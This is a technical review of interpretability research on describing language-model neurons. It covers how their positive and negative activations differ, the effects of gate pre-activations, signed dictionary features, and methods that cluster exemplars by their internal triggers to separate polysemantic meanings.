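Choi and colleagues' pipeline scores each description only on excerpts from its own side, so it never tests a neuron's positive and negative descriptions together. This matters most for descriptions that are too general. For example, a neuron might have activations of 10 on two tokens about the East coast, −10 on two about the West coast, and 0 on two others. The description "American coasts" would score a perfect 1 on each side, because each side's excerpts mention only one coast. If a simulator had to predict all six activations with their signs, "American coasts" would score 0, because it does not separate the two coasts. "East coast" alone would score 0.87, and "East coast positive, West coast negative" would score 1. The database's scoring method cannot distinguish this last description from "American coasts".

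Choi and colleagues also did not compare two descriptions with a single one based on exemplars of both signs, so the high scores show that describing each side separately is workable, but not that it captures more of the neuron than one well-written sentence would. Avrahamy and colleagues made a direct comparison in 2026.

Within one sign, the database has the same weakness as every earlier one. A neuron that activates positively on both dice and poetry still gets one sentence for both. Every prompt used a different selection of exemplars, so the candidates may have included a good description of each, but the pipeline keeps only the top scorer. Some of the descriptions seem to combine several things. In the lists that Arora and colleagues print, one description covers "car", "short" and "interesting", and another covers both "HAL" followed by "9000" and the word "one". These neurons may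 be polysemantic, or the explainer may have listed marked tokens without finding what they share.

Choi and colleagues stress that their descriptions cover only the extremes of a neuron's activity. When they traced a model's behaviour to individual neurons, the important neurons sometimes had activations well below those in the exemplars, and a description written from the exemplars may not fit these weaker activations. They planned to extend the method to cover them.

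Choi and colleagues also report that "bible" neurons were active on text that had nothing to do with the Bible. They found this in Transluce's observability interface, which lets users search the neuron descriptions in ordinary language, see groups of neurons relevant to a question, and strengthen or suppress them to change the model's output. They suggest superposition as a possible cause, in which case the neurons have a second meaning for activations of the same sign, and a split by sign cannot separate the two. Alternatively, the Bible might be only the most extreme example of something broader, such as numbered passages, and a better single description would be enough. Either way, a user who suppresses a "bible" neuron may change more than the description suggests. Choi and colleagues concluded from their trials that steering a model requires more precise descriptions, which also predict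 the related contexts in which a neuron stays inactive.

### Signed neurons in 2026

Transluce still describes each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The 2024 announcement listed a neuron's "Minimally Activating" and "Maximally Activating" excerpts separately, and Arora and colleagues write the sign into the neuron's name, so L23/N8079- is the negative side of neuron 8079 in layer 23. That neuron is the best argument for describing negative activations. Its negative side has the description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied this one activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most cases, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Of the 23 neurons they single out in the Dallas example, 13 were active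 on their negative side, so a database with only positive descriptions would have had no relevant description for them.

The descriptions were much less helpful for an addition task in the same study. Arora and colleagues gave Llama all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer depended on the answer's last digit. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random sum with a given last digit gets a larger contribution from the neuron than a random sum without it, so 0.5 is chance. For neuron 9154 in layer 28, the negative side reached 0.95 for sums ending in 8, and the positive side, whose contributions were smaller, reached 0.82 for sums ending in 7. The two signs appear to separate neighbouring digits, yet both descriptions are about years and dates, so a reader would take them for duplicates.

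The descriptions aren't exactly wrong. Dates dominate the exemplars because web pages and chats contain far more dates than bare sums. The negative side of neuron 10436 in the same layer reached 0.99 for sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. The marked tokens are "201" and "179", so the neuron activates just before a 7. A reader who already knows about the sums can find the digit in the description, but hardly anyone would guess it from the description alone. Arora and colleagues also found a neuron that strongly promotes odd sums when it is positive. Odd versus even is a true two-way contrast, but the database describes the neuron's negative side as the token "and" linking items in a list.

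A few months later the team changed what it describes. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that top exemplars show only where a neuron activates, while the cause may be much earlier in the text and the effect much later. They checked this on 128 neurons from each layer, with exemplars of both signs. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A description like 'the token "and"' may therefore name where the neuron activates and leave out what activates it.

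ADAG groups neurons that play similar roles on a set of prompts and writes two descriptions per group. The first covers the input tokens that drive the group, and Arora and colleagues reuse the explainer and simulator from 2024 for it. The second covers the group's effect on the next token. The descriptions are therefore split by cause and effect instead of by sign.

Sign still matters when neurons are grouped. Neurons that respond to the same input often push the output in opposite directions, so if a group contained both kinds, the effects of strengthening or suppressing it would partly cancel out. With standard k-means clustering into 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within a group were such opposites. Arora and colleagues reduced this to 0.1% by counting two neurons as similar only if both their inputs and their effects matched. On the Dallas question, one of the resulting groups pushes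 the output away from southern capitals. Switching it off raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%.

ADAG also scores positive and negative effects together, which the 2024 pipeline did not do for activations. The explainer receives the group's effect on each possible next token as a number from −10 to 10 and writes one description for the whole range. The same language model then predicts the numbers, including their signs, from the description alone. On eight groups assembled by hand, the automated descriptions of these effects scored 0.81 on average, and an expert's scored 0.65. So a single sentence can describe both directions of an effect and score well on a test that includes both, at least for groups of neurons on a narrow set of prompts.

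## What the negative side of a neuron does: evidence from 2025

Describing a neuron's negative activations separately is only useful if those activations have a meaning of their own. The state-capitals neuron in Llama shows that they can, but it might be an exception. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the question more broadly, though their most striking result concerns negative values in a neuron's gate, which are different from negative activations of the neuron as a whole.

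### Four combinations of signs

In a gated neuron, the gate product and the input product can each be positive or negative. Suppose the gate product is either 2 or −1, and the input product either 3 or −3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, which gives four possible activations:

| Gate product | Input product | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
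| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

A negative activation can therefore come from a positive gate with a negative input product, or from a slightly negative gate with a positive input product. The neuron subtracts its output vector in both cases, but the two may occur on quite different text. Positive activations also combine two cases, since the gate and the input product can be both positive or both negative.

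Lists of extreme exemplars mostly contain positive-gate cases. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate would need an input product of about 19 to reach −5.28. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that strong activations of neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, fall into two groups of roughly equal size, one positive and one negative, both with a positive gate. A pipeline like Transluce's, which collects the extremes of each sign, will rarely include the weak activations that come from a negative gate.

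Yet the weak activations can make more sense than the strong ones. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron near the end of the open model OLMo-7B whose negative activations make the word "again" more likely. Its gate vector points away from "again" and its input vector points towards it. The most negative activation they found, −3.48, is on the word "door" in a sentence about a doorjamb, where nothing suggests "again". They suspect that the model's state sometimes points away from "again" by accident, because of superposition, and that the neuron corrects this. On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate product is slightly negative and the input product is positive, so the activation is also negative, but weaker. An explainer shown only the most negative examples would probably never mention "again".

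### Setting negative gates to zero

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model relies on negative pre-activations. They worked mainly with three gated models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B) and focused on a small set of unusual neurons known from earlier work as Wasserstein neurons.

To find the Wasserstein neurons, they ran each model on Wikipedia text and recorded every neuron's gate product at every token. They rescaled each neuron's values to have mean 0 and variance 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance between these values and a standard bell curve. This distance is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. They selected the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest distance, about 143 of 14,336 in Llama. This selection ignores the input product,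 so it picks neurons whose gate products have an unusual distribution, whatever the signs of their activations.

Wasserstein neurons also tend to give very different gate products for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues measured this by taking random pairs of inputs and dividing the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. In Llama, the top 1% of neurons by this measure were mostly Wasserstein neurons, and repeating the main experiments with this top 1% gave similar results.

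Just before SiLU, Kong and colleagues replaced every negative pre-activation of the chosen neurons with zero and left positive ones alone. In the table above, this changes −0.81 and 0.81 to 0 and leaves 5.28 and −5.28 unchanged. The intervention removes weak activations of both signs but keeps the strongly negative activations that Transluce's pipeline describes.

Clamping 2% of the neurons in this way still doubled perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in Llama and Mistral, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had far less effect.

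A model that predicts text badly will do worse at almost everything, so Kong and colleagues needed a control that damaged the model equally overall. They clamped the neurons whose gate products were closest to a bell curve, adding more until perplexity had risen as much as it did with 1% of Wasserstein neurons. For the benchmarks, they had to clamp the bottom 40% of neurons in each layer of Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

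They then tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, and the model is right if it assigns that one the higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Perplexity-matched | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
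| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, while clamping 40% or 50% of the other neurons slightly improved their scores. Scores fell much less on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of contrasts. TSE covers only three kinds of rules: agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. The clamp seems to have badly damaged some of the models' grammatical abilities without destroying their grasp of grammar in general.

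The pattern in Llama was reversed on eight tests of other abilities, including science questions, common sense and reading comprehension. The Wasserstein clamp raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points on average, and the perplexity-matched clamp raised it by about 11. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, since each clamp does more damage than the other on one kind of test. Mistral shows the same pattern, with average drops in score of 1.0 and 8.1 points. In Qwen the drops were 2.0 and 1.7 points, so the Wasserstein clamp did slightly more damage on both kinds of test and there is no double dissociation. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the models vary, and the link to grammar is clearly weaker in Qwen.

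In Llama, the extra prediction errors were mostly on articles and other determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, rather than on nouns or main verbs. The early layers mattered most, and clamping Wasserstein neurons in just the first four raised the error rate on the "ever" sentences by 20 percentage points.

### How small negative values can carry information

Kong and colleagues illustrate how such small numbers could matter so much with neuron 5176 in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B, an older model with plain neurons that use GELU. They looked for pairs of tokens whose inputs were similar but whose pre-activations were far apart. The top ten pairs were nearly all function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of them, both pre-activations were negative, but by different amounts.

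GELU preserves some of this difference. It maps a pre-activation of −0.5 to about −0.15 and one of −3 to about −0.004, so the neuron subtracts a little at the first token and almost nothing at the second. The clamp sets both to zero.

Other neurons in the same layer also separated recognisable kinds of token. One distinguished "and" from various other tokens, while others picked out past-tense verbs, punctuation or numbers. A description could include these meanings, but they might not appear among the exemplars with the highest activations. Kong and colleagues found them by comparing pairs of tokens that a neuron separates, including tokens at which it would look inactive. They suggest that counting the parts of speech in these pairs could be a starting point for an automated pipeline, though they didn't build one.

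The mechanism is less common in Llama, where the most strongly separated pairs usually have one positive and one negative pre-activation. The clamp did more grammatical damage in layers where more pairs had two negative pre-activations. But Kong and colleagues point out that the clamp erases the difference between two negative values, so part of this correlation may come from the design of the experiment.

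They also ran a test that avoids some of this problem. They reversed the sign of SiLU's negative outputs and kept their size, instead of removing them. In the worked example, this would swap −0.81 and 0.81. Doing this to 2% of Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, which was even worse than setting the same neurons' positive pre-activations to zero. The model evidently depends on the direction of these small contributions as well as their size.

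These results are good evidence that the negative region of the gate is useful, especially for grammar, but not that each polarity needs its own description. The effects Kong and colleagues removed occur at both signs of activation, and most are too weak to appear in either list of exemplars. Describing them would require collecting examples by the sign of the gate instead. The experiment doesn't test whether strongly negative activations have a meaning of their own, because the clamp never changed them.

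### Strongly negative activations

Gerstner and Schütze looked at such activations directly in six neurons from the last few layers of OLMo-7B. For each neuron, they projected the weight vectors onto the vocabulary to see which tokens the vectors matched, then searched 20 million tokens of the model's training text for the neuron's strongest positive and negative activations.

In most of these neurons, one side was much stronger than the other, and the stronger side was often easier to interpret. One neuron, whose positive activations promote "there", reached 14.41 on "here or", just before "there". Its most negative activation was −2.31, in a legal phrase about consideration being issued or paid. A polarity-split pipeline would describe each side of this neuron separately, although the negative description would be based on activations about a sixth as strong.

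Another neuron activated more strongly on its negative side, reaching −6.14, compared with a maximum of 2.67 on its positive side. The −6.14 came in a sentence ending "puts you on multiple webpages at", where the neuron promotes "when". The actual continuation was "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the sentence is a machine-made paraphrase of one containing "at once", and many of the neuron's other strong negative activations were on "at" in places that called for "at once". The positive side suppresses "when" in contexts unrelated to time. A pipeline that described only positive activations would miss this neuron's more informative side.

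These six neurons probably make lopsidedness look more common than it is. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons that clearly promote or suppress a few tokens, and they admit that this could be called cherry-picking. In five of the six, the gate and input vectors are noticeably aligned or opposed. When the vectors are aligned, the two products tend to have the same sign, which favours positive activations. In most neurons the two vectors are close to perpendicular, so neither sign is favoured in this way.

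Shabalin and Piotrowski worked out what this geometry means for the two signs. For large positive z, SiLU(z) is close to z, so a strong activation is approximately

activation ≈ (gate vector · x) × (input vector · x)

With the earlier example of a gate vector (1, 1) and an input vector (1, −1), this becomes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), or x₁² − x₂². If the gate product is positive, the neuron has a strong positive activation when the first entry of x is large and a strong negative one when the second entry is large. More generally, the positive side responds to states that point along the sum of the gate and input vectors, and the negative side to those that point along the gate vector minus the input vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these two directions are nearly perpendicular in the models they studied. Across 300 sampled neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the directions that drove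 strong activations roughly matched the prediction.

A gated neuron thus works much like two detectors, one that adds a shared output vector and one that subtracts it. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise researchers to treat the two signs as distinct semantic units when comparing neurons with other features. This supports giving each sign its own description.

But perpendicular directions can still be related in meaning. The two directions here both contain the gate vector, so the two sides share a condition, such as the mention of an American place in the two-coasts example. Gerstner and Schütze's results suggest that contrasts like this are fairly common. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons have an output vector that clearly resembles, or clearly opposes, one of the two vectors they read with. More than 80% of these are like the idealised "review" neuron, which, when its gate condition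 holds, pushes the state further in the direction it already leans. So at least a fifth of all neurons should have two sides with opposite effects on the model.

Even then, the negative side may be hard to put into words. "A verb is due and the next word will probably not be 'review'" covers many unrelated situations, whereas the same description without "not" identifies a recognisable one. An explainer that looks for a topic shared by those unrelated situations may well find a false one.

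The classification also depends on the gate being positive. When the gate is slightly negative, a neuron that normally strengthens a leaning weakens it instead. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, note that a gate that is usually closed can be negative on average, so the neuron's average effect can have the opposite sign from what its weights suggest. A description based on weights would then fit the neuron's rare strong activations better than its ordinary weak ones.

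### A test with transcoders

Besides evidence from neurons' own weights, Shabalin and Piotrowski have evidence from transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Its features can't have negative activations. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were near copies of individual neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons with such copies typically had two, one for each sign.

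A transcoder needs two features to copy both sides of a neuron, so finding two is not surprising in itself. But training could have left out the negative side if it contributed little to the layer's output, and in most cases training kept it. This is evidence that negative activations matter to the model's computation, though a feature can matter even if its meaning can't be described in a sentence.

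To check for meaning, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a fully automated test of how easily texts that activate one feature can be told apart from texts that activate another. They ran it separately on the positive and negative sides of neurons. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range. This fits what Choi and colleagues reported about weaker activations in Llama. The published comparison doesn't show whether negative sides did worse than positive ones.

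One of their case studies shows a negative side with a precise function. Earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had found features that track how many characters have appeared since the last line break, which helps the model predict the next break. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of the eight clearest ones closely followed a single neuron. One matched the negative side of neuron 4858, which is most active at a particular distance along the line. An explainer would struggle to identify this function from exemplars, since the excerpts could be about anything.

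### Dictionary features with two signs

Researchers have asked a similar question about the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. In the usual designs, units can't be negative, so a concept with two ends, such as male and female, needs two units that point in opposite directions.

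Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that the standard TopK SAE splits up what ought to be a single feature. Their alternative keeps the units with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign. If four units have the values 4, −6, 1 and 3 and the SAE may keep two, standard TopK keeps 4 and 3, whereas AbsTopK keeps −6 and 4. They show a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in pairs of otherwise identical sentences.

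AbsTopK reconstructed the internal states of four models, with between 70 million and 4 billion parameters, more accurately than the usual designs at most settings. Using its features to steer a model toward safer behavior also did less damage. In layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, such steering lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 52.2 to 51.0 with AbsTopK and to 48.5 with TopK. AbsTopK also scored slightly higher on the safety test.

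The advantage in reconstruction may depend on the training procedure. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK on both Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The paper also notes that signed units effectively double a dictionary's capacity for the same number of parameters. That gain doesn't require a unit's two ends to be opposites, just as the two sides of a gated neuron don't have to be. The example of "man" and "woman" shows that the two ends can contrast, but the sentence pairs were built around that contrast, so they can't show what else activates the feature or how many features are like it.

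The comparison with neurons is also limited by geometry. The two ends of an AbsTopK feature are exactly opposite directions in the model's state, which is a reason to call them one axis and look for a single description of both. The two sides of a gated neuron, however, usually respond to nearly perpendicular directions, and only their effects on the residual stream are exact opposites. Zhu and colleagues' objection to splitting a feature in two is therefore much weaker against writing two descriptions of what activates a gated neuron. It applies better to descriptions of the neuron's effect on the output, where a single sentence can cover both signs.

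## Grouping examples by what triggered the neuron, 2024 to 2025

A pipeline that separates two meanings on the same side of a neuron, such as dice and poetry, has to sort the exemplars into groups by similarity. It can compare what the texts mean, as *NeuronScope* does, or what made the neuron activate inside the model. Sorting by topic may only separate the datasets, as with the BERT neuron, so several methods from 2024 and 2025 compare the internal triggers, in the hope that the groups will reflect the neuron.

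### Neuron embeddings

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, proposed computing only the first half of a plain neuron's dot product, the multiplication of matching entries, without the addition. The list of products, which Foote calls a neuron embedding, shows how much each entry contributed:

neuron embedding = x ⊙ w

Here x is the state that enters the MLP layer at the activating token, w is the neuron's input vector, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries of the neuron embedding add up to the pre-activation, apart from a term that is the same for every text.

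The method computes one neuron embedding for each exemplar, at the token with the strongest activation. The distance between two exemplars is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so the distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones, regardless of length. Hierarchical clustering then starts with every exemplar in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are within 0.5 of each other. Foote calls the resulting groups feature clusters.

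Suppose the state has three entries. The first is large inside a list, the second is large inside quoted speech, and the third is positive for cooking and negative for football. The neuron's input vector is (2, 2, 0.25), so it responds to lists and quotations but hardly to whether the text is about cooking or football.

| Text | State | Neuron embedding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, in the list of ingredients | (3, 0, 4) | (6, 0, 1) | 7 |
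| Match report, in the list of goalscorers | (3, 0, −4) | (6, 0, −1) | 5 |
| Interview, in a quotation from a chef | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 6, 1) | 7 |

Clustering the states would group the recipe with the interview, since both are about cooking and their states are only 0.36 apart. It would leave out the match report, which is 1.28 from the recipe. With neuron embeddings, the recipe and the match report are only 0.05 apart, and each is about 1 from the interview. The method groups these two texts, despite their different subjects, because the same entry activates the neuron in both. An explainer shown this group would have a good chance of writing "items in a list".

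The example suits the method because each entry of the state has its own meaning. In a real residual stream, features are directions spread over many entries, and the products depend on the axes the model uses to store its state. Suppose the input vector is (1, 1) and two texts have the states (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their embeddings are also (2, 0) and (0, 2), at a distance of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the input vector becomes (√2, 0) and the states become (√2, −√2) and (√2, √2). The activations are unchanged, but both embeddings are now (2, 0), at a distance of 0. Foote chose the method partly because it adds no structure from outside the model. The numbers it uses do come from the model, but that doesn't show that the entries are the right parts to compare.

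### What the clusters looked like in GPT-2

Foote ran GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with plain neurons, on 10,000 web texts. For each neuron, Foote kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of the highest known activation. These were the first found rather than the strongest, because weaker activations tend to show more varied behaviour.

One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, which grouped different wordings of the same idea. Two of the six concerned numbers of events and were close together in the hierarchy. Foote found such related but distinct behaviours to be quite common. The record of merges is useful because, unlike a flat list of groups, it shows which groups nearly became one.

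Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, at a ratio of almost 50 to 1. Twenty exemplars picked at random would include the rare behaviour only about a third of the time, so a pipeline with prompts of ordinary size would usually describe only one meaning for this neuron. Clustering makes it practical to collect many more exemplars and show the explainer a few from each group.

Foote also compared neuron embeddings with the plain states, without the multiplication. Across all neurons, the median distance within clusters was 0.21 for neuron embeddings and 0.31 for states, and the median distance between clusters was 0.73 for neuron embeddings and 0.63 for states. Neuron embeddings therefore gave tighter clusters that were further apart, but Foote measured each set of distances in the same vectors that had produced the clusters. A reader may not recognise what the examples in a tight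 cluster have in common, and Foote reports only informally that neuron embeddings led to fewer errors. Foote didn't have a language model describe the clusters, but expected that clustering first would help automated pipelines.

In a side experiment, Foote trained a sparse autoencoder on a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, adding a penalty for units whose neuron embeddings varied. The mean distance between a unit's exemplars fell from 0.21 to 0.08, but the share of units active on each input rose from 2.4% to 9.1%, and the network lost more accuracy when the autoencoder's output replaced the original activations. Foote guesses that each unit had moved to a single, broader feature. A small distance can therefore mean that a unit responds to something very general, which may be no easier to describe.

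### Splitting image neurons by circuit

A few months earlier, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, had applied a similar idea to image classifiers. They assumed that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, meaning the set of earlier neurons that lead to the activation. For each of a neuron's 100 strongest images, they computed how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed to the activation of neuron k:

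contribution of i = aᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

The derivative measures how much aₖ changes when aᵢ changes slightly. If the step between the layers is linear, the derivative is the weight, and the contribution is the same kind of product as in Foote's method. But the entries here are outputs of individual neurons, so the choice of axes is much less arbitrary than in a residual stream.

Dreyer and colleagues then used k-means to sort the contributions into two groups, which they treat as two "virtual" neurons. For one neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, this separated printed letters from orcas, and for another, it separated badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

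To test the groups, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and compared the crops with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Images were more alike within groups, and less alike between groups, than when they clustered the activations of the neuron's whole layer. This held for three ResNets and for two to five groups. The contributions gave better groups because they mostly leave out content that doesn't matter to the neuron, while the whole layer's activations also reflect it. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, this content includes aeroplanes and boats, much as the state in the recipe example also reflects the subject.

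Splitting brought only a modest improvement for most of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50. The improvement was much larger for a few hundred, which are the most likely to be polysemantic.

Dreyer and colleagues grouped images but left the model unchanged. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) rebuilt part of the network in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. One channel of ResNet-50 (a channel is a neuron applied at every position in the image) activates for both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They replaced such channels with one copy per class, removed from each copy the connections that mainly served the other class, and added a correction channel to keep the total the same. On new images, the copies averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own class and slightly negative values for the other. This is stronger evidence than well-separated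 clusters, because it shows that the channel responds to the two classes through largely separate connections. The method needs class labels to find these connections, though, and ordinary text has none.

### Clustering by circuit, then merging

In October 2025, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, from the same Berlin institute as the *PURE* team, used circuits in an automated description pipeline. Their paper, *Circuit Insights*, tests their method, CircuitLens, on transcoder features instead of neurons. These features are supposed to have one meaning each, but some still have several. Transcoders also make it easy to calculate what contributed to an activation.

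CircuitLens takes 100 exemplars from across a feature's whole range of activations. For each one, it lists the earlier features that contributed strongly, along with the attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part) and how far back each of them looked. It drops contributors that appear in only a few exemplars, then measures how far the lists overlap:

overlap = number of shared contributors / number of contributors in either list

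If one exemplar has contributors A, B and C, and another has B, C and D, they share two of four contributors, so their overlap is 0.5. A density-based algorithm then finds sets of exemplars with enough close neighbours and leaves out the rest as noise.

An explainer describes each cluster from shortened texts that contain only the activating token and the tokens that contributed to its activation. This can reveal patterns that a text's topic obscures. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B activated on many different things, but the shortened texts showed that these had usually been mentioned before or came with words such as "this" or "former".

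In a last step, the explainer merges the cluster descriptions into one sentence of fewer than 30 words. Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored these sentences with language-model judges. Clarity measures whether texts written to match the description activate the feature, responsiveness whether the feature activates more on matching texts than on others, and purity whether it activates mainly on matching texts. They compared CircuitLens with a standard pipeline that shows the explainer strong exemplars in full. The averages over the ten layers they tested are:

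| Method | Exemplars | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | strongest, from 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens | whole range, from 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Standard pipeline | strongest, from 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

With the same data, CircuitLens did much better than the standard pipeline on clarity, somewhat better on responsiveness and about the same on purity. With the small dataset and the whole range of activations, it matched the standard pipeline on clarity but did clearly worse on responsiveness and purity. How much clustering helped is unclear, because CircuitLens also shortens the texts and adds information about the model's output, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues didn't test it without clustering. They also didn't compare the merged sentence with the separate descriptions.

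Merging gives one description per feature, which is easier to search and fits existing scoring methods, and it can repair a split that should not have happened. But it also discards much of what the clustering found. Features in layer 7 had 4.5 clusters on average, which leaves about six words for each. The merging prompt instructs the explainer to look for recurring themes and combine overlapping elements into one idea, so dice and poetry become "pastimes". One feature in layer 21 has a cluster of medical texts in which the model is about to name a body part, and another cluster that depends on earlier features for dashes. A merged sentence could mention both, but a reader who sees the feature activate could no longer look up which cluster is responsible. A database could avoid this loss by keeping the separate descriptions and using the merged sentence as a heading.

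In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) clustered contributions as *PURE* does, then divided a unit's incoming weights among subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original unit's output. They tested this on small language models, where the units were entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream rather than neurons in the usual sense. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, the single description of one unit was "text describing software development and troubleshooting", while the descriptions of its subunits included font styles in web design, the Middle East, and consecutive items or events.

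Across that layer, a judge using the descriptions classified 62% of new texts correctly for whole units and 76% for subunits. The simulation score rose from 0.015 to 0.083, which is still very low. In another test, a judge had to find the one text out of five that didn't activate the subunit. It succeeded 20.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but 38.3% of the time when the other four texts had activations above 75% of the maximum.

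### Trigger or meaning

Grouping by trigger can keep together examples that grouping by meaning would separate. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in different groups, although the neuron apparently treats them alike. This counts against *PURE* on their main test, but they regard it as a weakness of the test and ask whether a method should separate what looks different to people or what is different to the model. The same question applies to the Llama neuron that responds to "ab" in texts about finance, software and astronomy.

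The trigger is the better predictor of when a neuron will activate, but someone still has to put it into words. "Triangular shapes" is easy to write once a person has spotted the pattern. If a group's examples share forty contributors and no evident topic, an explainer may find nothing to say or may invent a theme. Dreyer and colleagues describe some neurons as abstract and difficult to understand.

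Grouping by trigger can also split one meaning into several groups. Knives, forks and spoons may reach a faceted neuron through different earlier neurons, and the method would then report three groups where one word would do. In two of the ResNet-50 neurons, near-identical images of a single class (lacewings in one neuron, buckeyes in the other) formed a tight group, and all the remaining images formed the second group. Most of these methods also look only one step back. If a neuron in the layer below already mixes dice and poetry, both meanings arrive through the same entry, and the products don't separate them. CircuitLens has less of this problem because it traces contributions through several layers and through features that are less mixed than neurons.

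### How many groups?

Each of these methods needs a setting that directly or indirectly determines how many meanings a neuron appears to have. The simplest is a fixed number of groups. *PURE* uses two in its main experiments, and PRISM, a 2025 pipeline that groups texts by meaning, always uses five. A fixed number will be wrong for many neurons. Dreyer and colleagues show neurons that seem to have three meanings, which two groups separate badly. Using two groups also splits neurons that have only one meaning.

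An algorithm can also try several numbers and keep the best. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try two to five groups and choose by the silhouette score, which compares each exemplar's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

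If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the silhouette is 0.75. The score needs at least two groups, so a single group is never an option. Gupta and Kumar check for false groups by comparing the score with scores for randomly rotated copies of the data. But rotating finished vectors, unlike changing the axes before Foote's multiplication, leaves all the distances between them unchanged, so the copies contain exactly the same groups and the check can't show whether those groups are real. Bağcı and colleagues used a more informative control on the image model DINOv2. When they divided each unit's weights at random, the top images for a subunit were about as similar as those for the undivided units (36 out of 100). With their method, the similarity was 65.

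Foote's threshold allows any number of groups, including one, but the number depends on setting the threshold at 0.5. Hesse and colleagues use an equivalent cut-off and call a channel polysemantic if the average contributions for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5. The clock and cauliflower channel has a similarity of 0.47, so a cut-off of 0.45 would have counted it as having one meaning, although few people would see what the two classes have in common.

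The choice of clustering threshold can split one meaning into several or merge several into one. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on colour words. When they allowed neighbours to be up to 0.8 apart (1 minus the overlap), all the exemplars formed one cluster about colours and materials. At 0.7, their usual setting, the feature had one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and bags, while white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock were classed as noise. They consider the single cluster clearer, and admit that their usual setting often subdivides features that have only one meaning. The average of 4.5 clusters per feature in layer 7 is therefore a doubtful measure of how mixed those features are.

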